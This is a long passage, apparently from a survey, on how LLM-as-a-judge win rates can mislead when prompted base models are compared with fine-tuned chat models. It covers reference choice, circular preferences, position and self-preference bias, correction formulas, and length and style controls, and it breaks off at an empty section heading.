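Adding prompts usually helps more than adding references. For a fixed number of judgments, Gao and colleagues found that rankings agreed better with the human ranking when they used more prompts and fewer comparisons on each. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that extra references improved the ranking, but by less than the difference in ranking quality between using the strongest model and using a randomly chosen one as the only reference.

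### When preferences form a circle

Ranking models against a single reference requires assuming that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to the reference and the reference to C, it also prefers A to C. A judge that weighs several qualities at once can violate this assumption.

Suppose three answers to one prompt differ in accuracy, detail and clarity:

| | Accuracy | Detail | Clarity |
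|---|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B | C |
| Middle | B | C | A |
| Worst | C | A | B |

The judge prefers whichever answer is better on two of the three qualities. A beats B on accuracy and clarity, B beats C on accuracy and detail, and C beats A on detail and clarity. If B is the reference, A wins and C loses, so A ranks above C, although the judge would prefer C if it compared the two directly. Using A or C as the reference misranks the other two in the same way.

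Xu and colleagues found no circular preferences in the overall win rates of their 20 models when they combined both answer orders. When the judge, GPT-4 Turbo, saw each pair of answers only once, in random order, they found one, in which the judge preferred Qwen1.5 72B Chat to Yi 34B Chat, Yi to Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus to Qwen.

The contradictions that Xu and colleagues counted on individual prompts often involved ties, such as treating A and B as equal and B and C as equal, but preferring A to C. They counted any preference between 47.5% and 52.5% as a tie. Without that rule, their rate of contradictions for three closely matched models falls from 8.45% to 2.86%. *TrustJudge* (2025) also includes contradictions with ties in its non-transitivity ratio, so a high figure under such a definition need not mean many cases where A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A.

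The quality of the judge mattered more. GPT-3.5 Turbo, a weaker model, gave contradictory verdicts on 21% to 23% of prompts, whether or not the three models were closely matched. On more than 96% of prompts, at least one of its three preferences changed when the order of the answers was reversed. GPT-4 Turbo was much more consistent, and averaging its verdicts over both orders reduced its contradictions by 17% to 44%.

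With three closely matched models, asking the judge to reason before deciding raised the number of prompts with contradictions from 68 to 153 out of 805, even though the judge became less sensitive to the order of the answers. Giving it a checklist for each prompt, without asking for reasoning, reduced the number slightly, from 68 to 64.

Xu and colleagues then ranked the 20 models 20 times, using each one as the reference. Only 20% of the models kept the same position in every ranking, and on average 61% kept their position between two rankings. This measure is strict, since two neighbours that swap places both count as having moved. Some inconsistencies in the margins were quite small. GPT-4 Turbo tied with GPT-4o, which won 68% of its comparisons with Claude 3 Opus. If the results were consistent, GPT-4 Turbo would also have won 68% against Claude 3 Opus, but it won 72%.

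### Tournaments, filters and averaging

To address this, Xu and colleagues propose a round-robin tournament in which the judge compares every pair of models and a Bradley-Terry model combines the results. After adjustment for answer length, the tournament ranking had a Kendall's tau of .86 with Chatbot Arena, compared with .82 for the AlpacaEval ranking.

A full tournament takes many matches, so they also designed a shorter one. A new model first meets a random opponent and then the models closest to its current estimated strength. Adding a model to a list of 20 takes about five matches instead of 20, and the rankings were almost as good as those from the full tournament.

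Huang, Sun and Yang (2026) try to repair the data instead. In *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, they reword each prompt several times, compare all the models on every version, and discard the versions whose verdicts contain too many circles (A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A). The remaining verdicts fit a single ranking better. But circles are most common when models are close, so the filter may remove the prompts on which the models are hardest to separate.

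The regression in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) can predict the leaderboard that any other reference model would produce, without new judgments. But it gives each model a strength and an adjustment for the difficulty of the prompt, so it cannot detect cycles (A beats B, B beats C, C beats A) among comparisons that nobody has made.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that these contradictions matter less than they seem to, because averaging over hundreds of prompts reduces the circles and leaves a usable ranking, even if a judge is inconsistent on single prompts. Xu and colleagues' main set of overall win rates contains no circles, which supports this view.

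*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) explains why averaging works. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the verdict between two answers of nearly equal quality is close to a coin toss, so reversals are normal and mostly cancel out over many comparisons. A wrong verdict on two answers of very different quality distorts the ranking more.

Six language models judged 200 school texts that teachers had compared for ease of understanding, and 200 graded student essays. On the school texts, Gemma 3 4B chose the same text after the order was swapped in only 22% of pairs, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4 nano. Yet the two models' rankings agreed with the teachers' about equally well, with rank correlations of .68 and .69. Across both collections, a judge's consistency on pairs of very different texts was a good predictor of how well it ranked the texts, but its consistency on pairs of similar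 texts was not.

This is good evidence that an inconsistent judge can still rank a varied collection. It is weaker evidence that such a judge can rank two models of similar strength, and Brocai and Becker say that close pairs will matter more when researchers compare closely matched systems. They also tested texts written by people rather than answers from chat models. Averaging removes errors that favour different models on different prompts. But if a reference consistently favours one model, for instance because that model imitates the reference's style, adding more prompts won't remove the error.

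### Comparing the two models directly

To find out whether a prompted base model is as good as its chat version, it is better to have the judge compare their answers directly. This avoids comparing each model with a third and assuming that the judge's preferences are transitive. Don-Yehiya and colleagues recommend avoiding an outside reference whenever the question is about particular models, such as a new method and the existing one it might replace.

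Direct comparison also takes only one judgment per prompt, while comparing two models through an outside reference takes two. It gets more information from the prompts too. When both of Han's 13B models beat text-davinci-003 on a prompt, those results didn't show which model's answer was better, but a judge who saw the two answers together might have had a clear preference.

Han did not report a direct comparison between the chat model and the prompted 13B model. The two references imply that the chat model would win either 56% or 68% of comparisons. A direct win rate over 300 prompts has a standard error of at most 2.9 points, so one more run on the same prompts could have shown which prediction was closer. Detecting a true win rate of only 55% would still require about 617 prompts on which the judge did not declare a tie.

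A study of three models, such as a prompted base model, a lightly fine-tuned version and the full chat model, can compare all three pairs with three judgments per prompt, the same number needed to compare each model with an outside reference. With four or more models, comparing every pair takes more judgments than using a reference, but a researcher can test only the pairs that matter to the question and report those win rates.

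A direct win rate doesn't show how either model compares with other models. For a leaderboard of many models, a common reference may be the only practical choice. Don-Yehiya and colleagues advise picking a reference with mid-range performance and reporting what share of the prompts were informative. A small trial is enough to rule out the worst candidates. With only ten prompts and at least three models, their estimates of how informative each reference would be had a correlation of more than .86 with the results from the full benchmark.

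## How much does the result depend on the judge?

Comparing a prompted model directly with a fine-tuned one removes the need for a reference model, but a judge still has to choose between their answers. A model judge sometimes prefers the answer that people would reject. If such errors are equally common in both directions, they pull the win rate towards 50%. If they favour one kind of answer, they can show a lead where there is none or hide a real one.

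### Agreement and its ceiling

To check a judge, researchers collect people's preferences on a sample of answer pairs and count how often the judge makes the same choice. The raw percentage flatters the judge, because random choices between two answers would agree with people about half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

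A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. If chance agreement is 50%, a judge that agrees with people 80% of the time has a kappa of (0.80 − 0.50) ÷ (1 − 0.50), or 0.60.

People also disagree with each other, which limits how well any judge can do. In the 2023 MT-Bench study, two people agreed on about 63% of comparisons when ties counted as a verdict and on 81% when ties were left out, according to *MindTailor* (2026). Strong model judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time on general chat tasks, as *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) recounts. A good judge of 2023 therefore agreed with a person about as often as another person did. The match was weaker on mathematics and reasoning than on writing and role-play, according to Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*

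Newer judges have barely improved on these figures. In March and April 2026, *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges against the human preferences in MT-Bench. The judges agreed with people 78.8% to 85.1% of the time when ties were excluded. GPT-4o, from 2024, scored 83.2%, and Claude Opus 4.6, from 2026, scored 84.8%.

The same judges had kappas of only .38 to .51. Norman and colleagues attribute the gap between the percentages and the kappas to chance agreement, which they put at about a third. But at that chance level, 85% agreement would give a kappa of .78. More likely, their percentages leave out ties while their kappas include them. A kappa of .48 would then correspond to raw agreement of about 65%, close to the 63% between people in 2023.

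The judges differed far more on JudgeBench, a test in which one answer is objectively correct. GPT-4o had a kappa of .31 there, GPT-4.1 had .49 and Claude Opus 4.6 had .88. So a judge can match people's preferences about as well as any other judge and still miss many errors of fact or reasoning. Norman and colleagues switched off the models' built-in reasoning, so some judges might do better in normal use.

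Agreement also depends on the subject. In *DSArena* (2026), three current judges matched people's votes on data-analysis work only 66% to 67% of the time, and replacing the voters with any of the three judges changed the ranking of the models. The judges more often favoured analyses that used more tools and produced more files, while people tended to prefer faster work and richer visuals. In *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026), no judge had a kappa above .25 when comparing replies to hateful posts.

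Low agreement between a judge and people can reflect disagreement among the people themselves. *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026) had people and a judge choose the more persuasive of two arguments. Pairs of people agreed 56% of the time, while the judge agreed with the majority of people 72% of the time. A majority vote averages out individual quirks and is easier to match than a single vote, so these figures don't show that the judge is better than a person. The fair test is to compare how often the judge matches the majority with how often a person does when their own vote is left out of it.

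A judge may give a misleading ranking even if it agrees with people as often as they agree with each other. In a simulation by Brocai and Becker, judges that each picked the winner people chose 60% of the time produced better or worse rankings depending on where their mistakes fell. When comparing just two models, it matters most whether the mistakes favour one of them.

### First or second position

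The order of the answers matters most when they are close in quality, because their content then gives the judge little reason to prefer either.

Norman and colleagues showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 5.3 for GPT-4.1 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Qwen was also one of the most repeatable judges, giving nearly the same verdicts every time it saw the same prompts, so repeating a test without changing the order would not have revealed its position bias.

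A small average gap can hide many changed verdicts, since a judge may favour the first answer on some prompts and the second on others. On MT-Bench, the median judge changed its verdict on 9% of pairs when the answers were swapped. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025) found higher rates in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, using two sets of answers to 650 questions. The easy set came from six models of very different ability, while the hard set came entirely from Gemini 2.5 Flash, so its answers were much closer in quality.

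| Judge | Inconsistent verdicts, easy pairs | Inconsistent verdicts, hard pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5 Chat | 14.3% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 16.4% | 50.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 22.1% | 57.3% |
| People | 14.5% | 33.2% |

The figures for people also include disagreement between individuals, because different people judged the two orders. The figures for models include some randomness, because Feng and colleagues ran the judges at their default temperatures.

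The size of the effect depends on both the task and the judge. On MT-Bench, Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points. But when it compared summaries in *BayesJudge* (2026), it gave conflicting verdicts on 908 pairs and chose whichever summary came second in 794 of them. Long answers can be especially difficult to judge. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 chose the same position in both orders for 55.6% of the pairs in one collection.

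The usual remedy for position bias is to judge each pair of answers in both orders, as Arena-Hard does. If the verdict changes with the order, the pair effectively counts as a tie. Neither model then gains from its position, but the ties shrink the measured difference between the models. Suppose the verdict changes with the order on 30% of prompts, and the fine-tuned model wins 60% of the rest. Its win rate is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50%, or 57%. But people might have preferred the fine-tuned model on 60% of the tied prompts too, which would have made its win rate 60%.

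### Answers from the judge's own family

A judge may also favour its own answers or those of related models. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* describes earlier work that linked this preference to how familiar the text is to the judge. If familiarity is the cause, a judge could favour any answer in a style close to its own, whichever model produced it.

The size of a judge's preference for its own answers is hard to measure, because a strong model's answers may win on merit. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) used a task in which models made selections, so that they could separate authorship from style and quality. When the judges didn't know who had made a selection, they slightly preferred other models' selections to their own. Labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score, and labelling it as another's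 lowered it, even when the label was false.

These results support hiding the names of the models, which most win-rate tests already do by calling the answers A and B. They don't show how much a judge favours familiar prose in ordinary chat answers. Vaugrante and Hagendorff found a possible case of this when ten models marked answers written by Gemini 3.1 Pro as correct or incorrect. Nearly all the errors made by Gemini 3.7 Flash, a model from the same family, were wrong answers it marked as correct. But every answer came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, so Gemini 3.7 Flash may be lenient towards all answers.

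This preference could have affected Han's comparison, in which GPT-4 judged base models prompted with examples from GPT-3.5 Turbo, which has the same developer as GPT-4. The base models' answers might have been more familiar to GPT-4 than those of Meta's chat version, which would inflate the base models' results. But when the models were compared with ChatGPT, its answers would have had the same advantage. Han's figures can't show how large either effect was.

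The simplest precaution is to choose a judge unrelated to the tested models, the reference model and the source of any example answers. Another is to combine the verdicts of several judges from different developers. Feng and colleagues found that a panel of three weaker models gave 13% fewer inconsistent verdicts on easy pairs than its best member alone, and 4% fewer on hard pairs. Having copies of one model debate the answers usually made the verdicts less consistent.

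A panel of judges doesn't remove a bias that all its members share. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of a model's behaviour tended to match the model's own description of itself, while people's ratings of the same behaviour did not. If every judge favours the same polished manner, which may partly be a matter of length and style, their agreement is weak evidence of what people would prefer.

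### Rewording the instructions

A judge may give different verdicts when the same question is worded differently. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (*JudgeSense*, 2026) measured this with 880 items and 25 judges, none of them from OpenAI. They gave each judge the same item in two wordings, and also repeated a prompt unchanged to measure how often the verdict changed for reasons other than the wording.

If a judge repeats its verdict 98% of the time on an identical prompt and 93% of the time after a rewording, the rewording has cost 5 points of agreement. The average costs were:

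| Task | Agreement lost through rewording |
|---|---|
| Rating a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Deciding whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Choosing the better of two answers | 4.5 points |
| Choosing the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

Win rates depend on choices between two answers, where the effect was small. Bellibatlu and colleagues treated losses under 2 points as unimportant in practice, and after allowing for similarities between judges from the same developer, they could not establish that the loss for this task was larger. The loss was greater for coherence ratings, partly because a five-point scale has more neighbouring scores that a rating can shift to. Sorting the ratings into high and low reduced the loss to 7.4 points. This is another reason not to treat average ratings and win rates as interchangeable.

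These figures replace those from an earlier version of the benchmark, which Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew after review. Among other faults, that version always put the correct answer first, so a judge that always chose the first answer would get a perfect score.

Vaugrante and Hagendorff compared prompts, rating scales and ten models in October 2026, and also found mostly small effects. Their judges rated the sentiment and toxicity of sentences, and the average rating differed from people's by about 0.11 points on a scale from 1 to 7. Changing only the scale could move a judge's average toxicity rating by up to 0.93 points, mainly because judges rated sentences as more toxic on a scale from −3 to 3. When the judges marked 600 answers to difficult questions as correct or incorrect, they were right 96.5% of the time on average. That figure is somewhat inflated, because most of the reference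 verdicts were based on agreement among the same judges.

The choice of model mattered most overall, and lower reasoning effort made no meaningful difference. The prompt affected the kind of error more than the number of errors. Wrong answers that the judges accepted made up 81.3% of their errors with a short prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one. Averaging the ratings of three different models reduced their deviation from people's ratings by more than a third. The study didn't test preferences between chat answers, so the effects on win rates may differ in size.

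Fixed criteria can also make a judge's comparisons more consistent. Feng and colleagues had the judge write one set of criteria for each question and apply it to every pair of answers, which reduced inconsistent verdicts on the hard set by 16.1%. The judge's criteria may still differ from the ones people would use, so researchers still need to check its verdicts against people's.

### Correcting for known errors

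If researchers know how often a judge makes each kind of error, they can estimate the win rate that people would have given. Lee and colleagues adapt a formula that medical statisticians use for imperfect diagnostic tests. It needs two quantities, which for a win rate without ties are:

- **Sensitivity:** among prompts on which people prefer the tested model's answer, the share on which the judge prefers it too.
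- **Specificity:** among prompts on which people prefer the other answer, the share on which the judge agrees with them.

The correction is:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If the judge has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.70, and gives the tested model a win rate of 55%, the corrected rate is (0.55 + 0.70 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.70 − 1) = 0.25 ÷ 0.50, or 50%. On 100 prompts where people prefer each model 50 times, this judge would correctly give the tested model 40 of its 50 wins and wrongly give it 15 of the other model's, for a total of 55. The tested model's lead would therefore come entirely from the judge's errors.

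The same judge also makes real differences look smaller. Two models with true win rates of 50% and 60% would have observed rates of 55% and 60%, halving the gap.

To estimate the judge's sensitivity and specificity, researchers need human verdicts on a sample of the same kind of comparison. They estimate sensitivity from the tested model's wins and specificity from its losses, so the sample must include enough of each. The proportion of wins need not match the full test. Lee and colleagues show that their correction stays accurate when the proportions differ, as long as the judge's error rates are the same in both, while several alternative methods become biased.

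The correction can require many human verdicts. In the example, with 805 test prompts and 100 human verdicts of each kind, the 95% interval extends about 14 points on either side of 50%. Even with unlimited judge verdicts, reducing that to 5 points would take about 1,140 human verdicts. Having people judge the test prompts directly would give the same precision with only about 385 verdicts.

Correcting for a judge's errors can give a more precise estimate than using the same number of human verdicts to estimate the win rate directly, but only if the judge is accurate enough. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must exceed about 85%. Lee and colleagues found that none of seven judges, including Claude Opus 4.6, met the condition on Chatbot Arena comparisons involving the 2023 model Alpaca 13B. GPT-4.1 mini met it on AlpacaEval when estimating GPT-4's win rate.

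They also tested the correction on the win rates of six older models in Chatbot Arena, using 10% of the human votes to estimate the error rates. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, the correction reduced the bias for every model, but the intervals were 18 to 27 points wide. With Gemini 3 Flash, the uncorrected win rates matched the human ranking of all six models in none of 100 trials, and the corrected ones matched it in 37. With GPT-4.1, whose uncorrected ranking was already good, the correction reduced the number of fully correct rankings from 86 to 46 because the estimated error rates were noisy. When they used 40% of the votes to estimate the error rates, the correction improved the ranking.

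The formula is unreliable when sensitivity and specificity add up to about 1. The judge is then close to guessing, and the denominator is close to zero, so small errors in the estimates produce large errors in the result. Handling ties requires a larger version of the formula, with an error rate for every combination of human and model verdict, and therefore more labels.

Judge error distorts the comparison between prompting and fine-tuning most seriously when the judge's error rates differ between the two models. Suppose both models have a true win rate of 50% against an outside reference. The judge's sensitivity and specificity are .8 and .7 for the prompted model but .9 and .6 for the fine-tuned one, because it favors the fine-tuned model's style. The observed win rates are then 55% and 65%. Correcting both with the judge's error rates for the prompted model gives 50% and 70%, which doubles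 the false gap from 10 points to 20.

Researchers can avoid this by collecting human verdicts separately for each model. Error rates may also differ between long and short answers or between types of prompt, and Lee and colleagues suggest estimating them within each group. Comparing the two models directly is simpler because it needs human verdicts on only one pair. The sample that people judge should still resemble the full test in its prompts and answers.

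### Human judges and questions with several good answers

All these checks use people's verdicts as the standard, but people also make mistakes. The 20 graduate-level judges in Feng and colleagues' study averaged 7.3 minutes per comparison of two answers in the easy set and 10.4 minutes in the hard set. At the slower pace, judging Arena-Hard v2.0's 750 prompts once would take 130 hours. Judges who work faster may miss a subtle error in a long answer, and those without the right expertise may prefer an answer that confirms a false belief.

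Lee and colleagues' correction can't fix such mistakes. It estimates which answers these people would prefer, so if they overlook an error in a proof, the corrected win rate won't reflect it either. Prompts on mathematics, programming or medicine therefore need expert judges or an independent way to check the answers.

Many other prompts have no single right verdict, even for an expert judge. If a user asks for advice on changing careers, one person may reasonably prefer a short, direct answer and another a detailed one. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, call such rating tasks indeterminate. They distinguish between real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the effect of making someone choose one verdict when several seem reasonable.

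If judges have to pick a winner, two who both think either answer would do may pick different ones and appear to disagree. Allowing ties helps, although people and models use them at different rates. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), people called a tie in 22% of their ratings, while Gemma 4 called one on 0.6% of pairs and GPT-5 mini on 7.4%.

A model judge can also agree with people as often as they agree with each other and still have a large bias, if many prompts are indeterminate. Suppose the fine-tuned model is clearly better on 30 of 100 prompts, the prompted model is clearly better on another 30, and either verdict is defensible on the remaining 40. If people choose at random on those 40, any two of them will agree on about 80 prompts, and the fine-tuned model's win rate will be about 50%. A model judge that always chooses the fine-tuned model on those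 40 will also agree with each person on about 80 prompts, but its verdicts will give a win rate of 70%.

Guerdan and colleagues showed that this problem can affect which judge researchers choose. They had five commercial models judge whether online comments were toxic. The usual method for choosing a judge reduces people's ratings to one supposedly correct label per comment. The judge it selected performed 34% worse than the one selected by a method that allowed for several reasonable ratings. The size of the effect may differ for preferences between chat answers.

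They recommend asking people to mark every verdict they consider reasonable instead of forcing them to pick one. In the example, people would then report 30 clear wins for each model and 40 prompts on which either answer could win.

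## How much of a win is length, style or flattery?

When two answers are about equally good, a judge may pick the longer one, the more neatly formatted one or the one with the warmer tone. This can distort a comparison of prompting with fine-tuning in either direction. A base model readily copies the style of its in-context examples, so if the judge rewards that style, prompting will look more effective than it is. Fine-tuning a model towards human preferences can raise its win rate in the same way, because the model learns to write whatever scores well, which may include padding and praise.

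### One sentence about length

Dubois and colleagues measured how much a model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate changes when a single instruction changes the length of its answers. They asked each model either to give as much detail as possible or to be as concise as it could without leaving out necessary information. GPT-4 Turbo is also the reference model, so its win rate with no extra instruction is 50% by definition. Each cell shows the raw win rate, then the length-controlled one.

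| Model | Asked to be concise | No extra instruction | Asked for detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% / 41.9% | 50.0% / 50.0% | 64.3% / 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B Instruct | 13.7% / 23.0% | 18.3% / 23.7% | 24.6% / 23.2% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% / 18.2% | 15.7% / 25.3% | 24.4% / 30.3% |

Without length control, changing the wording of one sentence moved GPT-4 Turbo's win rate by 41 points. A researcher comparing a prompted model with a fine-tuned one could accidentally produce a gap that large by choosing example answers that are longer or shorter than the fine-tuned model's usual answers.

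### How length control works

The length-controlled win rate estimates how often the judge would have preferred the tested model if its answers had been as long as the reference's. Dubois and colleagues get it from a logistic regression, which predicts the log-odds of a win (the natural logarithm of the odds) as a sum of three terms:

log-odds of a win = model term + length term + prompt term

- **Model term:** the gap in strength between the tested model and the reference, as in the Bradley-Terry model.
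- **Length term:** φ × tanh(d ÷ s). Here d is the length of the tested answer minus the length of the reference answer, s is the standard deviation of these differences, and φ is how strongly length sways the verdicts on this model. The tanh function levels off at 1, so an answer that is already much longer gains little from growing further.
- **Prompt term:** an allowance for the fact that the reference is harder to beat on some prompts than on others.

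The calculation then goes as follows:

1. Estimate the difficulty of each of the 805 prompts from the results of all the models on the leaderboard.
2. Keep those difficulties fixed and fit the remaining coefficients to the judge's verdicts on one tested model. Because each model has its own fit, adding a new model leaves the earlier scores unchanged.
3. Set the length term to zero on every prompt, convert the log-odds back into a probability, and average over the prompts.

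Suppose a model has a model term of −0.4 and a φ of 1, and on an average prompt its answer is one standard deviation longer than the reference's. The length term is tanh(1), or 0.76, so the log-odds are 0.36 and the predicted chance of winning is 59%. With the length term at zero, the log-odds are −0.4 and the chance is 40%, so the model's lead came entirely from length.

Someone could cheat a simple version of the method by cutting a model's bad answers down to a few characters, because the regression would then attribute the losses to shortness. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7%, but the length-controlled win rate was 25.9%. Adding a mild penalty on large values of φ brought the length-controlled rate down to 12.2%.

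### What length control changed

On the leaderboard of March 2024, models with short answers rose. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the reference's, went from 15.8% to 30.2% and gained 20 places. A version of Mistral that its developers had fine-tuned on preferences wrote answers 28% longer than the reference's. It fell from 34.9% to 30.0% and lost eight places.

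Open models trained with RLHF fell the most. Dubois and colleagues note that this would be expected if their developers had been optimising for AlpacaEval and had exploited its bias towards longer answers. RLHF doesn't always have this effect, since GPT-4 and Claude were also trained with it and they rose.

The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena's human ranking increased from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. With so few models, the improvement is likely but not certain (p = 0.07). It is also little evidence about how well models of similar ability are ranked, since most of the 38 differ widely in ability.

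Length control also removed only part of the effect. Claude 2.1 still gained 12 points when the instruction changed from concise to detailed. Either the regression didn't fully correct for length bias, or the detailed answers were better.

### Is a longer answer a better one?

A longer answer may deserve to win because it explains more, so removing the effect of length can also remove some of the quality. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, tested whether a GPT-4 Turbo judge rewards length itself or the information that comes with it. Answers pasted three times had a win rate below 50% against the originals. Answers padded with broad, unrelated details also lost. When Hu and colleagues asked for more or less detail, detailed answers beat ordinary ones and ordinary ones beat concise ones.

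So the judge picked answers mostly for having more information, not more words. Hu and colleagues used this finding to write a system prompt that asked for a detailed, relevant and logical answer. Without changing either model's weights or knowledge, the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's win rate on AlpacaEval from 50% to 70.2%, and that of the chat version of Llama 3 70B from 34.3% to 56.5%.

A more informative answer may be false or may not be what the user needs. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) found that models judging answers to questions about images tended to favour the more informative answer over the correct one. The models were right more than 65% of the time when the more informative answer was wrong in 32% of pairs, but barely better than chance when it was wrong in half of them.

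People also prefer longer answers. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), a test of models that hold spoken conversations, found a length bias of 12.9% in human judges and 17.3% in model judges. If the same is true of written answers, removing the whole effect of length corrects a model judge by more than is needed to match human judges.

The size and even the direction of length bias now depend on the judge. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five models 50 pairs of answers in which the longer one was about 2.8 times as long and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter. It was +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, −0.04 for GPT-4o and −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4. In another 25 pairs, the shorter answer was a cut-off version of the longer one, and all five judges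 correctly preferred the complete answer at least 88% of the time. A length coefficient estimated for one judge therefore can't be reused for another.

It is sensible to report both the raw and the length-controlled win rates. If a fine-tuned model leads only on the raw rate, its lead depends on its longer answers, and someone has to read a sample to find out whether the extra text was useful.

### Formatting and tone when people vote

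Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, has a similar adjustment. *Does style matter?* (2024), by LMSYS, the research group that started the site, adds four features to the site's Bradley-Terry regression: the differences between the two answers in length, headers, bold text and lists. Each difference is divided by the total for both answers, so 20 extra tokens count for more between two short answers than between two long ones.

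Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while the three formatting features had coefficients of 0.019 to 0.031. If 0.249 is the change in log-odds for one standard deviation of relative length, an answer longer by that much would beat an otherwise equal one about 56% of the time. When LMSYS left length out of the regression, the coefficient for lists rose from 0.031 to 0.111, which suggests that the higher figure partly reflects length.

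Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o mini from 6th place to 11th and Grok-2 mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. These rankings come from people's votes, which researchers use as the standard for checking model judges. Style had therefore been affecting that standard, including the rankings that length-controlled AlpacaEval matched so well.

Arena's *Sentiment Control* later added emoji and emotional tone to the regression. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. With these controls, two expressive models, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, fell in the ranking, while the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. The Llama model is a clear case of a developer trying to win votes. Arena said in April 2025 that Meta had customised this version to optimise for human preference and should have made that clearer (statement reproduced in Willison,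 2025). Arena then added the version that Meta had released to the public.

These regressions can't prove that style caused the votes. In LMSYS's example, a worked explanation in a reasoning problem makes an answer both longer and better. A cheerful model may also happen to give better answers. To isolate the effect of style, a researcher would have to change the style of an answer while keeping its content fixed.

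Methods of style control are still changing. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a second leaderboard based on people's votes, which adjusts for length, formatting and how long each answer takes to load. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena added corrections in May 2026 for two newly noticed biases, one favoring the left-hand answer and the other favoring models from the same developer as the model used earlier in the conversation. Arena's *Product Changelog* announced in July 2026 that the site also ranks models automatically, using reward models trained on its users' preferences, which may include their taste in style.

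### Formatting and tone when models judge

Soumik held the content fixed by comparing pairs of answers that said the same thing, one formatted and one in plain prose. Four of the five judges clearly preferred the formatted version. The bias scores were 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.40 for Llama 3.3 70B and 0.10 for GPT-4o. For every judge, the formatting bias was larger than the effect of position, and for most it was much larger than the effect of length.

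To test whether formatting simply makes answers easier to read, Soumik had two people compare 30 of the pairs. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while the four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. With only 30 pairs, the human figure could easily be off by 10 points or more, so the bias is clear for the judges near 97% but less certain for the one at 73%.

In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) asked an Arena-Hard judge for an overall preference and separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness. Across the tested models, the style score had a correlation of .999 with the overall score, compared with .88 for correctness and .11 for conciseness. This doesn't prove that style decided the verdicts, because the judge's overall preference may have influenced its style scores, and good models tend to do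 well on several criteria together.

Their second experiment is better evidence, because they altered the answers. They took the output of their highest-scoring model, changed it in one respect and had GPT-4o mini judge it again:

| Change to every answer | Fall in the model's score |
|---|---|
| Blander, more repetitive wording | 8% |
| One important fact made wrong | 13% |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63% |
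| Rewritten in a sarcastic tone | 96% |

A serious factual error in every answer lowered the model's score far less than a sarcastic tone did. The two changes differ in size, though, because sarcasm alters the whole text and a factual error only one statement. The judge, GPT-4o mini, was also weak, and the best judges of 2026 catch many more errors. But most published comparisons of prompting with fine-tuning used judges from 2023 and 2024.

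Feuer and colleagues also found that preference training can raise a judge's score much more than it raises anything else. They started with versions of Llama 3 8B trained with SFT on different datasets, then applied direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. To measure the models' abilities, they combined 19 existing tests that have answer keys.

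| SFT dataset and further training | Arena-Hard | World knowledge | Following instructions | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magpie | 18.0 | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 |
| Magpie, then DPO | 40.8 | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 |
| Tülu | 4.3 | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 |
| Tülu, then DPO | 12.4 | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 |

DPO more than doubled both Arena-Hard scores, while world knowledge fell slightly. The Tülu SFT model did better than the Magpie SFT model on all three groups of tests, but its Arena-Hard score was a quarter as high.

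In a comparison with a prompted base model, this kind of bias would favour the fine-tuned side. Hu and colleagues found something similar for length when they compared three sizes of Tülu 2 before and after DPO. DPO raised the win rate by less when the reference answers were about as long as the tested ones.

### Confident answers with the wrong facts

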